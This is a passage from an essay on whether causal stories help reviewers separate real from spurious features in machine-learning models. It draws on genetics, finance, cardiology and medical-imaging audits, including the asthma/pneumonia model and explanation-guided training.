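| Reviewers find a story | 90 | 540 | 630 |
| Reviewers find no story | 10 | 360 | 370 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The review helps somewhat, since it removes 360 spurious features and loses only 10 real ones. But only 90 of the 630 features with a story are real, which is 14%, compared with 10% before the review.

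The odds that a feature is real start at 1 to 9, and finding a story for it multiplies them by a/b, which here is 1.5. To reach even odds, a/b would have to be 9. For example, reviewers who find stories for 90% of real features could find them for only 10% of spurious ones. A statistical test that detects 80% of real features and lets through 5% of spurious ones multiplies the odds by 16, and 64% of the features that pass it are real. If half the candidates were real to begin with, 60% of those with a story would be real.

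Nobody seems to have measured a and b for the features of trained models. But geneticists and financial economists have chosen some associations because they had a plausible story for them and found others by blind search, then tested both kinds on new data.

### Candidate genes for depression

Genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's liability to depression, according to twin studies. When reading DNA was expensive, researchers could test only a few genes, so they picked ones with a plausible role in the illness. An obvious choice was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. Part of this gene comes in a short and a long version. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people with the short version. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations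 by mid-2018.

By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes in this way, but few groups agreed. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, covered 26 of the genes and found a significant association for seven. Chance alone would have produced one or two, so a reviewer at the time could have cited some statistical support as well as a plausible story.

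A genome-wide association study tests millions of common genetic variants without requiring a causal story for any of them. At a 5% threshold, about 50,000 of every million irrelevant variants would pass. Geneticists therefore require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which reduces the expected number of false positives per million to 0.05. One such study compared 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without. Its strongest variant multiplied the odds of depression by only 1.044. Detecting an effect that small requires about 34,000 people, even at the 5% threshold. Yet 103 studies of how candidate genes interact with people's circumstances, published between 2000 and 2009, had a median sample of 345.

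In 2019, geneticists re-examined the 18 candidate genes that had each featured in at least ten papers on depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the analysis. For 16 of the genes, most earlier work had focused on a single variant. The team tested whether each of these variants affected eight measures of depression, either directly or by interacting with circumstances such as childhood trauma. Across the 640 tests, they would have expected about two positive results by chance at the lenient threshold they had registered in advance. They found one, in which each copy of a variant lowered the score for current symptoms by 1.7%. They did not find the famous interaction between the serotonin transporter gene and stress.

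In the same data, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about two thirds. This is evidence against the argument, made by defenders of candidate genes, that large studies measure depression too crudely to find the genes' effects. The team also ran simulations that assigned half of the diagnoses at random, and a sample of this size would still have revealed effects large enough for small studies to detect.

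The team also compared whole genes. As a set, the 18 candidates were no more strongly associated with depression than all other genes, so having a story was almost no evidence of a true association, and a/b was close to 1. One gene, for a dopamine receptor, showed a strong association in one dataset but not in the other. The team then tested the 16 strongest variants from the genome-wide search on an independent sample. Three passed the same threshold, which was within the range of two to seven that the researchers had expected because the effects are so small.

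Small samples and selective publication also contributed heavily to the older studies' problems. Among the interaction studies, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to repeat earlier ones. Plausible stories probably made weak statistics look sufficient, and they still attract researchers. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a recent review, describes candidate-gene signals as often biologically plausible, but describes a large, reliable interaction from a single variant as statistically unlikely.

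A reviewer of a trained model starts with better evidence, because every feature on the developer's list has already predicted the outcome in the training data, often across thousands of cases. But the causal stories may be no better, since saying that a texture lies within the lung and might therefore reflect disease is about as specific as saying that a gene is active in the brain and might therefore affect mood.

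### Mined and published predictors of stock returns

Finance researchers can compare associations that have a story with those that don't while holding the statistical evidence roughly equal. Academic journals have published more than 200 company characteristics that predicted which shares would do better than others. A predictor's return is what an investor would have earned by buying the shares at one end of its ranking and selling those at the other. Researchers usually explain why their predictor should work, and professors at leading universities review the paper, which takes about five years on average.

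Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, built a comparison group without using any theory. They took 242 financial variables, mostly from company accounts, and divided them, or their yearly changes, by one another to get 29,315 ratios. For each published predictor, they selected the ratios that had predicted returns in the same years with a t-statistic above 2, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. That left roughly 6,000 ratios. They then followed both groups past the end of the original sample.

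In the 2024 draft, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mined ratios kept 51%. Varma's *The Emperor Has No Alpha* reports 56% and roughly 50% from the December 2025 version. Adjusting for movements of the whole market changes these figures to 60% and 52%, but after a further adjustment for other standard factors, the mined ratios kept more of their return than the published predictors. Varma adds that the margins of error overlap. Peer review may therefore help a little, but much less than the effort behind it would suggest.

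The type of story should also have affected how much a predictor's return decayed. Some authors attribute a predictor to mispricing, a mistake that investors may stop making once they read about it. Others attribute it to risk. If certain shares return more because they are riskier, the extra return should survive publication, since knowing about a risk doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues read the papers behind 173 predictors and classified 105 as mispricing, 34 as risk, and 34 as agnostic because their authors did not settle on either explanation. The risk-based predictors lost about 66% of their return and the others 43%. The gap between the groups is only marginally significant, but the data clearly rule out the idea that risk-based predictors don't decay.

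Twenty-four of the predictors came with a mathematical model of the economy, and the more rigorous the model, the worse the predictor did afterwards. One rigorous model explains why companies that own a lot of property should earn higher returns, and its author calibrated it to match many features of the American economy. Its predictor earned 0.08% a month from 2005 to 2023. But only six predictors had models this rigorous, so the trend could easily be due to chance.

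Agnostic predictors did best. Varma puts their advantage at 9 to 31 percentage points, but the conclusion Varma draws, that less theory gives better results, goes too far. Many agnostic predictors use past share prices, which the mined accounting ratios leave out, and several of these price-based predictors have held up well. The paper calls the advantage modest in its latest conclusion, which himaginary (2026) reproduces in *does peer reviewed research help predict stock returns*.

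Chen and colleagues explain their result with a simple model. A predictor's return in the original sample is r = μ + ε, where μ is the stable part and ε is luck or something temporary. Only μ carries over to later years. Peer review therefore improves on mining only if, among predictors with the same r, the published ones have a higher μ on average. This is much the same condition as a > b in the calculation above, and their results suggest that academic stories did not meet it.

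They also mined data that should contain no information. Following a suggestion by the economist Campbell Harvey, they formed 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for instance by buying every company whose symbol starts with A and selling those that start with B. The portfolios that had done well in the original years earned about zero afterwards. So the crude judgement that accounts are informative about a company's prospects and ticker symbols aren't was very useful, while detailed theories about particular ratios added little. Similarly, reviewers of an image model may be able to reject printed letters and corner marks with confidence without knowing which of two textures inside the lung is the better sign of disease.

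The accounting data also probably contained relatively few spurious associations for a story to screen out. If all 29,315 ratios had been useless, about 1,500 would have passed the t-statistic threshold by luck. About 6,000 passed, so three quarters or more of those probably reflected a real pattern in those years. A story can separate real associations from spurious ones only when both are common. The candidate genes offered more opportunity to do this because most were spurious, but stories didn't help there either.

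### Predictors that investors traded away

A predictor that stops working was not necessarily spurious. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) followed about 200 published predictors of stock returns. The median one earned 0.48% a month up to 2005 and 0.19% from 2006, or 0.07% if very small companies are left out. Trading costs would wipe out that 0.07%. Even so, Chen and Welch regard the original patterns as real, and think investors removed them by trading on them.

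This limits how far the comparison applies to learned features in other fields. Traders can profit from exploiting a published stock predictor, which weakens it, whereas nobody profits from weakening the link between pneumonia and lung opacity. The results do show that a story could not identify which predictors would last, which is what a reviewer concerned about distribution shift wants to know, but they don't show that stories fail to identify real patterns that nobody is trying to exploit. Chen and colleagues also concede that returns are too noisy to separate the effect of publication from that of faster and cheaper trading.

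Some people in finance draw the opposite lesson from the same disappointing returns. In *Causal Factor Investing* (2022), Lopez de Prado argues that most research on stock predictors only reports associations, and that without a causal theory its findings are likely false. CFA Institute's *The Factor Mirage* (2025), adapted from later work by Lopez de Prado and Vincent Zoonekynd, tells investors to "demand causal justification" before they accept a model. It recommends that researchers draw the causal diagram, check it against evidence, and use it to choose their statistical controls.

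The article's main example is a *collider*, a variable that both the predictor and the outcome influence. Suppose a researcher tests whether high-quality companies earn better returns, and controls for return on equity, which depends partly on profitability and partly, according to the article, on how the shares performed. The fit to past data improves, but an investor can't use the result, because return on equity is known only after the shares have performed.

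Chen and colleagues tested economists' explanations rather than properly worked-out causal diagrams, as defenders of this view can point out, but the article gives no evidence that predictors with such diagrams last longer. It cites an index of popular strategies that has earned almost nothing since 2007, but Chen and Welch's account, in which investors trade the returns away, would explain that just as well. The collider example is more persuasive, and there a check on when each number becomes known catches the error. This check resembles Hill's temporality criterion, and a reviewer could apply it without judging whether any story is plausible.

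### Explaining a result and its opposite

One reason b may be high is that people can explain almost any result once they know it. In 1980, the psychologists Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave students case histories of firefighters. Some students read that the risk-taker did the job well and the cautious one badly, and others read the reverse. Both groups could explain what they had read, for example by reasoning that a bold firefighter acts fast in an emergency or that a careful one avoids disasters. Even after the researchers told them the cases were invented, both groups largely kept believing in the relationship they had been given, especially if they had written down an explanation for it.

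In a related 1977 study, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew the result of an experiment were more confident that it would happen again than people who had to consider each possible result in advance. The difference shrank when those who knew the result also had to think about how the opposite could have happened. The participants were mostly students judging brief descriptions, and specialists may do better on their own subject, though Selbst and Barocas are specialists and had trouble remembering whether the wolf or the husky was in the snow.

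Reviewers will accept fewer spurious features if they must write down whether they expect a feature to raise or lower the model's estimate before they see which it does. A spurious feature will match the prediction only about half the time. With the invented rates above, b falls from 60% to 30%, and if reviewers always predict the direction of real features correctly, 25% of the features that pass are real instead of 14%. That is a considerable improvement for almost no extra work, though most of the features that pass are still spurious.

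Language models have made plausible stories much easier to produce. The finance professors Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov screened more than 30,000 accounting signals and kept 95 that predicted stock returns and were new to the literature. They had Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, write four papers about every signal, each with a different theoretical justification. This produced 380 papers in roughly 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that people could use the method to "industrialize hypothesizing after results are known".

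Every signal got four stories, and more could presumably have been generated. This suggests that a developer with a language model can always get a story for a feature. It doesn't show that the stories were wrong, because the 95 signals had passed demanding statistical tests and some are probably real. If stories are as easy to get for spurious features, both a and b approach 100%, and the existence of a story would not help separate true associations from false ones. The defence would then depend on reviewers' ability to tell good stories from bad ones, and with four polished stories to read per feature, they would have less time for each.

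### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Medical experts had an unusually good story about sudden death after a heart attack. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and afterwards a main pumping chamber may contract before it has filled. These extra beats can turn into fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping blood. Some drugs suppress extra beats, so it seemed that they would prevent sudden death.

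The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour received flecainide, encainide or a placebo. The organizers stopped this part of the trial early. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of deaths and cardiac arrests, although the drugs had suppressed the extra beats.

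In an earlier, smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, nine of the 48 patients who took it died within six weeks, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. Among the patients whose heartbeats the researchers could still record at the end, severe arrhythmias occurred in 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts that the researchers concluded that the drug was an effective antiarrhythmic and that the study had not been designed to evaluate survival. They had a story in which fewer arrhythmias meant fewer deaths, so they focused on the arrhythmias. The results did not appear in a journal until 1993.

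The association behind the story was real, since patients with frequent extra beats after a heart attack did die more often. A model that used extra beats to predict death would have been reasonably accurate, even though its causal justification would have been wrong. The beats may be largely a sign of damaged muscle, which also puts the patient at risk. A feature with a wrong justification can thus stay useful for years, until someone changes the conditions. This model would have failed once doctors started prescribing the drugs, because treated patients would have had few extra beats and a low predicted risk while their true risk had gone up.

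Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. Jeremy Howick uses it to argue that statistical evidence is a better guide to treatment than mechanisms, which fits London's view that doctors can rely on a proven treatment without knowing how it works. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out Bennett Holman's reply that the drug industry's financial interests had distorted the evidence too badly for the case to support a general ranking of statistical evidence over mechanisms. If Holman is right, the people offering the causal story were as much of a problem as the story itself, which is a concern for a review in which the company selling the model supplies the justification.

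Doctors may also have applied the trial's result too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that CAST studied heart-attack survivors when few of them had their blocked arteries treated. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning, without relevant data, to other drugs of the same class and other kinds of structural heart disease. The extension was itself a plausible story, and it may have kept a useful drug from some patients.

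### Genetic evidence for drug targets

Causal evidence has a better record than plausible stories at separating true from false associations. A drug usually works by acting on a particular protein, called its target. Some people inherit a gene variant that makes that protein more or less active. They inherit it roughly at random and long before they fall ill, so comparing them with other people resembles a small, lifelong trial of a drug with the same effect.

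Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimate that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. If 9% of programmes without genetic support won approval, about 23% of those with it would, so most supported programmes would still fail. But nearly all the programmes in both groups started with a plausible story, so the genetic evidence separated better candidates from worse ones among mechanisms that already seemed plausible.

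The quality of the causal evidence seems to matter more than the size of the effect. Minikel and colleagues found that the advantage of genetic support grows with confidence about which gene is responsible, but hardly depends on how strongly the variant affects the disease. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* similarly found that support from OMIM counted for more than support from genome-wide studies. OMIM is a catalogue of inherited disorders in which researchers have usually identified the responsible gene, whereas genome-wide studies often point only to a stretch of DNA containing several genes.

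All these analyses cover past drug programmes, most of which companies did not choose for genetic reasons. According to *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, it is therefore unclear how much a company would gain by using genetics to select targets from now on, though newer methods might increase the gain. Genetic support could also be more common for diseases that researchers understand well for other reasons.

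Candidate-gene researchers started from a plausible story and looked for a correlation in a few hundred people. Researchers seeking genetic support for a drug target start from associations that have passed a strict threshold in very large samples, or from inherited disorders with a known cause, and use the element of chance in inheritance to argue for causation. A developer can sometimes use a similar chance event to find out what a model relies on, without a causal story. If a hospital replaces its scanner one weekend and the model's average risk score jumps on Monday while the patients are much the same as before, the model is relying on something about the scanner.

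### A face classifier and a theory of hormones

These comparisons all involve variables that people had already named, such as a gene or an accounting ratio. In a dispute about a face classifier, the story had to explain patterns that a network had learned. In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University announced a model that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, it identified which was which 81% of the time. For women, the figure was 71%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

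Wang and Kosinski connected this to an existing theory that exposure to certain hormones in the womb influences sexual orientation. The same hormones affect how the face develops, so gay men should tend to have more feminine faces than straight men, and lesbians more masculine faces than straight women. The average faces that the researchers computed seemed to fit this prediction. Gay men, for instance, had narrower jaws and longer noses. Hormones would then be a common cause of both facial shape and orientation, and the link should hold in any photograph that clearly shows the bones of the face. Wang and Kosinski also reported differences in grooming, and suggested that these fitted the theory too.

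Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied in 2018 with a survey of 8,000 Americans. Straight and lesbian women differed in how often they wore make-up, and gay and straight men in how often they wore glasses or had a beard. Answers to seven yes-or-no questions, mostly about make-up, hair and glasses, distinguished a lesbian from a straight woman in 70% of pairs, almost exactly the network's accuracy from one photograph. The three also argued that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the jaw look wider and the nose shorter.

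This second story is at least as plausible as the first, and it has the same weakness. Seven questions do as well as the network, but this doesn't show that the network used the answers. Similarly, the Dartmouth team could identify a clinic from a knee X-ray, but this didn't show that their models relied on that information. Both sides were explaining an accuracy figure before anyone had established which features produced it.

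In 2019, John Leuner tested some of the features on a new set of 20,910 photographs. The predictions were largely unaffected when people changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle, and head angle did not correlate with sexual orientation in this data. These results count against parts of the critics' story. But a model that saw only heavily blurred images, which show hardly any of the jaw's shape, still reached 63% for men and 72% for women. Some of the information must therefore lie in brightness or colour, which neither story had emphasized. Leuner left open how much comes from the shape of the face and how much from presentation and lifestyle.

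Photographs taken under uniform conditions would test the two stories against each other. If the classifier relies on bone structure, it should be nearly as accurate on passport pictures, and in countries where gay and straight people dress alike. If it relies on presentation, its accuracy should drop.

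## What expert reviewers catch when shown a model's features

Reviewers under the proposed rule would know which features a model relies on before they judged them, unlike the two sides in the dispute over the face classifier. People who think such a review works usually cite a 1990s project in which doctors found a dangerous mistake in a pneumonia model by reading the model.

### Asthma and pneumonia

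A project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The paper explains that the pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home the people who most needed that treatment.

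This rule would have passed a careless causal review. Asthma did lower the death rate, because it led to intensive care, so a developer could have written a true causal justification for it. But hospitals would have used the model to decide who gets that care, and the effect would then have disappeared. Asthma is therefore a shortcut in Bellamy and colleagues' sense, even though it influenced the outcome in the training data.

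The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too. The team knew several ways to correct it, but decided not to use the networks because nobody could see what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received intensive treatment and so have looked safe to send home.

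Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the project's patients with a type of model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up separate contributions to the log-odds of death:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the patient's risk and β₀ is a baseline. Each f_j is a curve that shows how one variable raises or lowers the risk, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of variables. The model had 46 single variables and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look at the effect of every one. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of the less readable methods tested.

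The model learned the asthma pattern again, but this time an expert could edit it. A typical patient has a score of about −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. Suppose asthma subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure), which lowers the risk to 7.6%. Without changing the other terms, the expert can set the asthma term to zero, which restores the risk to 10%, or change it to +0.3, which raises the risk to 13%. But the expert can't tell from the data how high to set it, because most of the asthma patients had received intensive care.

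The review worked because there were few variables, they had names, and the reviewers could see the direction of each effect. The doctors also firmly expected asthma to make pneumonia worse, and somebody knew how the hospitals treated patients with both conditions. The doctors' expectation was probably the most important factor, because it made them ask why the rule held.

Reviewers can miss a shortcut when a feature agrees with their expectations, as another term in the 2015 model shows. Blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement, rises with kidney damage and some other serious conditions. When nobody had measured it, the records contained a zero, and the model lowered its estimate of the patient's risk. Caruana and colleagues raise no objection, suggesting that doctors don't usually order the test for patients who look healthy. But this pattern depends on what doctors do, as did the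 admission of asthma patients to intensive care. If a hospital ran the model before the test results came back, seriously ill patients would also have a zero, and the model would underestimate their risk.

Caruana and colleagues noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. They suspected the same cause as with asthma and proposed to investigate before changing anything. The original project had not recognized either pattern, so its review seems to have missed some problems like the asthma one, even though it is the standard example of a successful review.

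The example is also unusually small. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, with 3,956 variables and more than 4,000 terms. They showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients, and they suggest sorting terms by importance when there are too many to examine. This is sensible, but a shortcut that affects few patients would rank low on most such lists.

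### Dermatologists and altered photographs

Image classifiers don't have named variables, so someone has to name their features before experts can review them. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. Two were consumer smartphone apps.

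For each classifier, the team trained generative models to make two realistic versions of a photograph, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. They adjusted the training so that the generator changed only things that moved the score in the intended direction. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described in their own words every difference they noticed. Their descriptions, collected over thousands of images, gave a list of the features each classifier used.

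| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Standing among dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Almost always towards malignant | Recognized sign of melanoma |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards malignant, most clearly in one classifier | Recognized and fairly specific sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varies between classifiers | In no diagnostic guideline, but may indicate sun exposure |
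| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in magnified images | Not an established sign, but may suggest where on the body the lesion is |
| Pink tint across the image | Varies between classifiers | None; probably lighting or camera settings |

The audit did not include a comparison without dermatologists, so nobody can quantify their share of its value. The images showed that a classifier relied on a feature, because its score moved when the generator changed that feature. The dermatologists named the features and judged them, with support from the medical literature. A layperson would not have recognized a blue-white veil or known that it is a good reason to suspect melanoma, but almost anyone could have noticed a pink tint and objected to it. The images therefore probably did more to expose the shortcuts, while the dermatologists did more to establish which features were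 sound.

DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the effect of the pink tint by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs by computer and running the classifiers again. As the dermatologists' notes had suggested, a pinker image made one classifier's output more benign and another's more malignant. The team could not test most of the other features this way because no existing technique could reliably change them one at a time. They also could not tell whether the darker surrounding skin in many "malignant" versions represented skin tone or poor lighting, which would both be worrying but need different remedies.

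The dermatologists could report only what they noticed and could describe, so their list might omit a subtle pattern with a large effect. Of the five classifiers, one of the smartphone apps agreed best with them about which image looked malignant, although others predicted melanoma more accurately. In one false alarm, the app had relied on dark pigment and an irregular pigment pattern, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a biopsy too. A classifier can therefore use medically sound features and still be wrong, or be less accurate than one whose features look worse. None of the five performed satisfactorily on the one set of photographs they had certainly not been trained on.

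### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

The dermatologists had time, a blinded procedure and a single task, describing differences. Most clinicians see a model's explanation while trying to treat a patient. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomized experiment testing whether explanations protect clinicians in that position from a model's errors. American regulators had asked developers to make their models' reasoning open to review, partly because they hoped this would protect clinicians.

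The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They read real cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Each participant saw two cases without any model, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such biased model, which predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced each prediction.

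Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. With one, their accuracy was:

| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have had no effect. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no model. On some X-rays, the heatmap clearly highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density reveals age, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who did not have it.

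This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps at the bedside, but weaker evidence against the proposed review. A heatmap that highlights the collarbone shows where the model is sensitive, but the clinician has to infer that the feature is age. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The clinicians also had no reason to expect a faulty model, and in Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers, people who weren't warned missed the shortcut too. A safety board would instead read a sentence such as "the model raises its estimate of pneumonia for patients over 80", and would have time to think and the power to refuse. The board might not object, since older people do get pneumonia more often. It would also need to know how much weight the model gives to age.

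Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing a model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. One of these found that people understood counterfactual images better than two kinds of heatmap and were more satisfied with them. That fits the dermatology audit, but the 118 participants were not medical experts. They also trusted the counterfactuals more, which would be a drawback if the model were biased.

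### Training a model to give acceptable explanations

Developers can also use an expert's judgement during training. In explanation-guided learning, an expert marks the part of each image that ought to matter. The network is then penalized both for wrong answers and for explanations that stray outside the marked area:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

A larger λ gives the explanation more weight. If this worked as intended, developers could build the reviewer's standards into the model and would have fewer shortcuts to justify.

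In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested it on small pictures of clothes pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They planted one of three shortcuts in the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the type of garment, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The garment's outline served as the expert's marking. They then tested the networks on images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the answer.

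Penalizing bad explanations made the explanations look better. The share of importance that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. The same markings helped more when the team used them to add training pictures with everything but the garment removed, which raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. To check what these networks relied on, the team compared their accuracy on the garment alone with their accuracy on the shortcut alone. The balance shifted towards the garment, most clearly for the coloured square and for backgrounds that were strongly tied to the answer. The method helped less with a colour cast on the garment itself, which remains when the background is removed.

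Dembinsky and colleagues interpret the result through Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. A developer who knew that reviewers would inspect heatmaps could train a network to produce reassuring ones, perhaps in good faith, and leave much of the shortcut in place. The reverse also happened in one setting with misleading backgrounds, where the network trained on isolated garments relied less on the shortcut, but all six explanation methods became less accurate at showing what affected its output. A reviewer comparing two networks could therefore trust the wrong one.

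The gains may be overstated, because the team chose λ by testing on images without the shortcut, which a developer unaware of the shortcut would not have. The images are also much simpler than medical scans. Still, the comparison suggests that an expert who can point to the relevant part of an image should help prepare the training data, and that reviewers should ask for results on altered inputs before looking at any heatmap.

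### Language models as reviewers

No hospital can ask a panel of doctors to judge thousands of features every time a developer retrains a model. A language model could do it in minutes. Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, tried this early on with GPT-3. They gave it the name and a short description of a variable, along with the prediction task, and asked whether the variable was important, Y or N. Its score for the variable was

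log P(Y) − log P(N),

and they kept the variables that scored above a threshold.

In one test, Choi and colleagues mixed variables from an American census into a table of measurements for diagnosing breast cancer, which lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89.4% to 85.1%. Selecting variables with GPT-3 restored it to 89.4%. GPT-3 kept a few census variables, including age and gender, which are relevant to breast cancer. But most census questions obviously have nothing to do with the shape of a cell nucleus. The task resembles rejecting ticker symbols as a guide to share prices, which people also do well, and it doesn't show that a language model could choose between two plausible signs of disease. Choi and colleagues also asked GPT-3 whether variables were important for prediction, and a shortcut is important for prediction in the training data.

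A test closer to the causal question used pairs of variables in which one is known to cause the other, such as the amount of fine aggregate in concrete and the concrete's strength. GPT-3 picked the right direction in 83.5% of pairs, compared with 58.7% for an algorithm that used only the numerical data. Most of these relationships are familiar, however, and GPT-3 may have read about many of them. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reviews work which found that language models identify known causal relationships from memory but fail to infer new ones from statistical evidence. Even the best models of the time did much worse on a 2024 test built from news that they had not seen in training.

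Newer models reason far better than those, but they may still repeat accepted opinion. If a developer in 2018 had asked a language model trained on the psychiatric literature whether the serotonin transporter gene matters for depression, it would probably have answered yes, because thousands of papers treated the link as established. Developers who consult the same language model will also all make the same mistake, whereas human reviewers might disagree. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that researchers should not feed a language model's causal judgements into their algorithms, even as a soft prior. That seems too strict for a first screening of obviously irrelevant variables, which GPT-3 already did well.

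Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, tested how far such judgements depend on names by giving language models the names and summary statistics of variables in six datasets. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, kept about 30% of the variables. In the three datasets where the task was to predict a number, the share of variance explained fell by 0.20 on average when the names were replaced with meaningless labels, and by 0.16 when they were swapped around. Names made little difference in the other three. This is a problem for learned features, because their names come from whoever interpreted them and may be wrong.

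The selection also discarded useful variables. Predictions of students' grades from all 30 variables explained about 30% of the variance, while those from Qwen's selection did slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone. Statistical methods restricted to a third of the variables also generally did better than Qwen's selection, so the small number of variables was not the only cause of its poor result. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B came closer to the statistical methods, but it kept 61% of the variables. Both models are well behind the best now available. Memar and colleagues also tested on data from the same source as the training data, where correctly removing a shortcut would lower accuracy too. Some of the variables may therefore have been right to discard.

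It is safer to have the language model propose suspect features and then test them experimentally. In Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not matter for the task, each written as a short test that a computer can run. The system keeps the patterns that correlate with a label and checks the correlation on held-out examples. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and a second one checks the rewrites. If the classifier then gives the label a lower probability, it was relying on the pattern.

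Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the training data, the word "never" nearly triples the odds of a contradiction. The experiments confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten suspected patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was trained on the same data but did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction. For classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, the experiments confirmed none of the suspected patterns. Correcting for them anyway did not help, so a reviewer who went by plausibility alone would have demanded an unnecessary correction.

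The experiments show only whether a classifier relies on a pattern. The claim that the pattern should not matter still comes from the language model. For sentences, accepting that claim is fairly safe, since anyone can see that "never" does not by itself make two sentences contradict each other. It would be less safe if a language model proposed brown spots on the skin as a shortcut, because dermatologists have not settled whether those spots should matter.

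### Missed shortcuts and rejected signals

Reviewers can approve a shortcut or reject a sound feature, and published cases mostly describe the first mistake. An approved shortcut eventually causes errors that someone may trace back to it, but there is no record of the patients a rejected feature would have helped.

When the pneumonia team rejected the neural networks, it gave up their higher AUC. Part of that advantage, but probably not all of it, may have come from patterns like the asthma one, which would raise AUC on test data from the same hospitals. The project's medical experts had also divided age and other measurements into clinically meaningful ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained their own model on these ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so the ranges, though reasonable, left out some useful detail.

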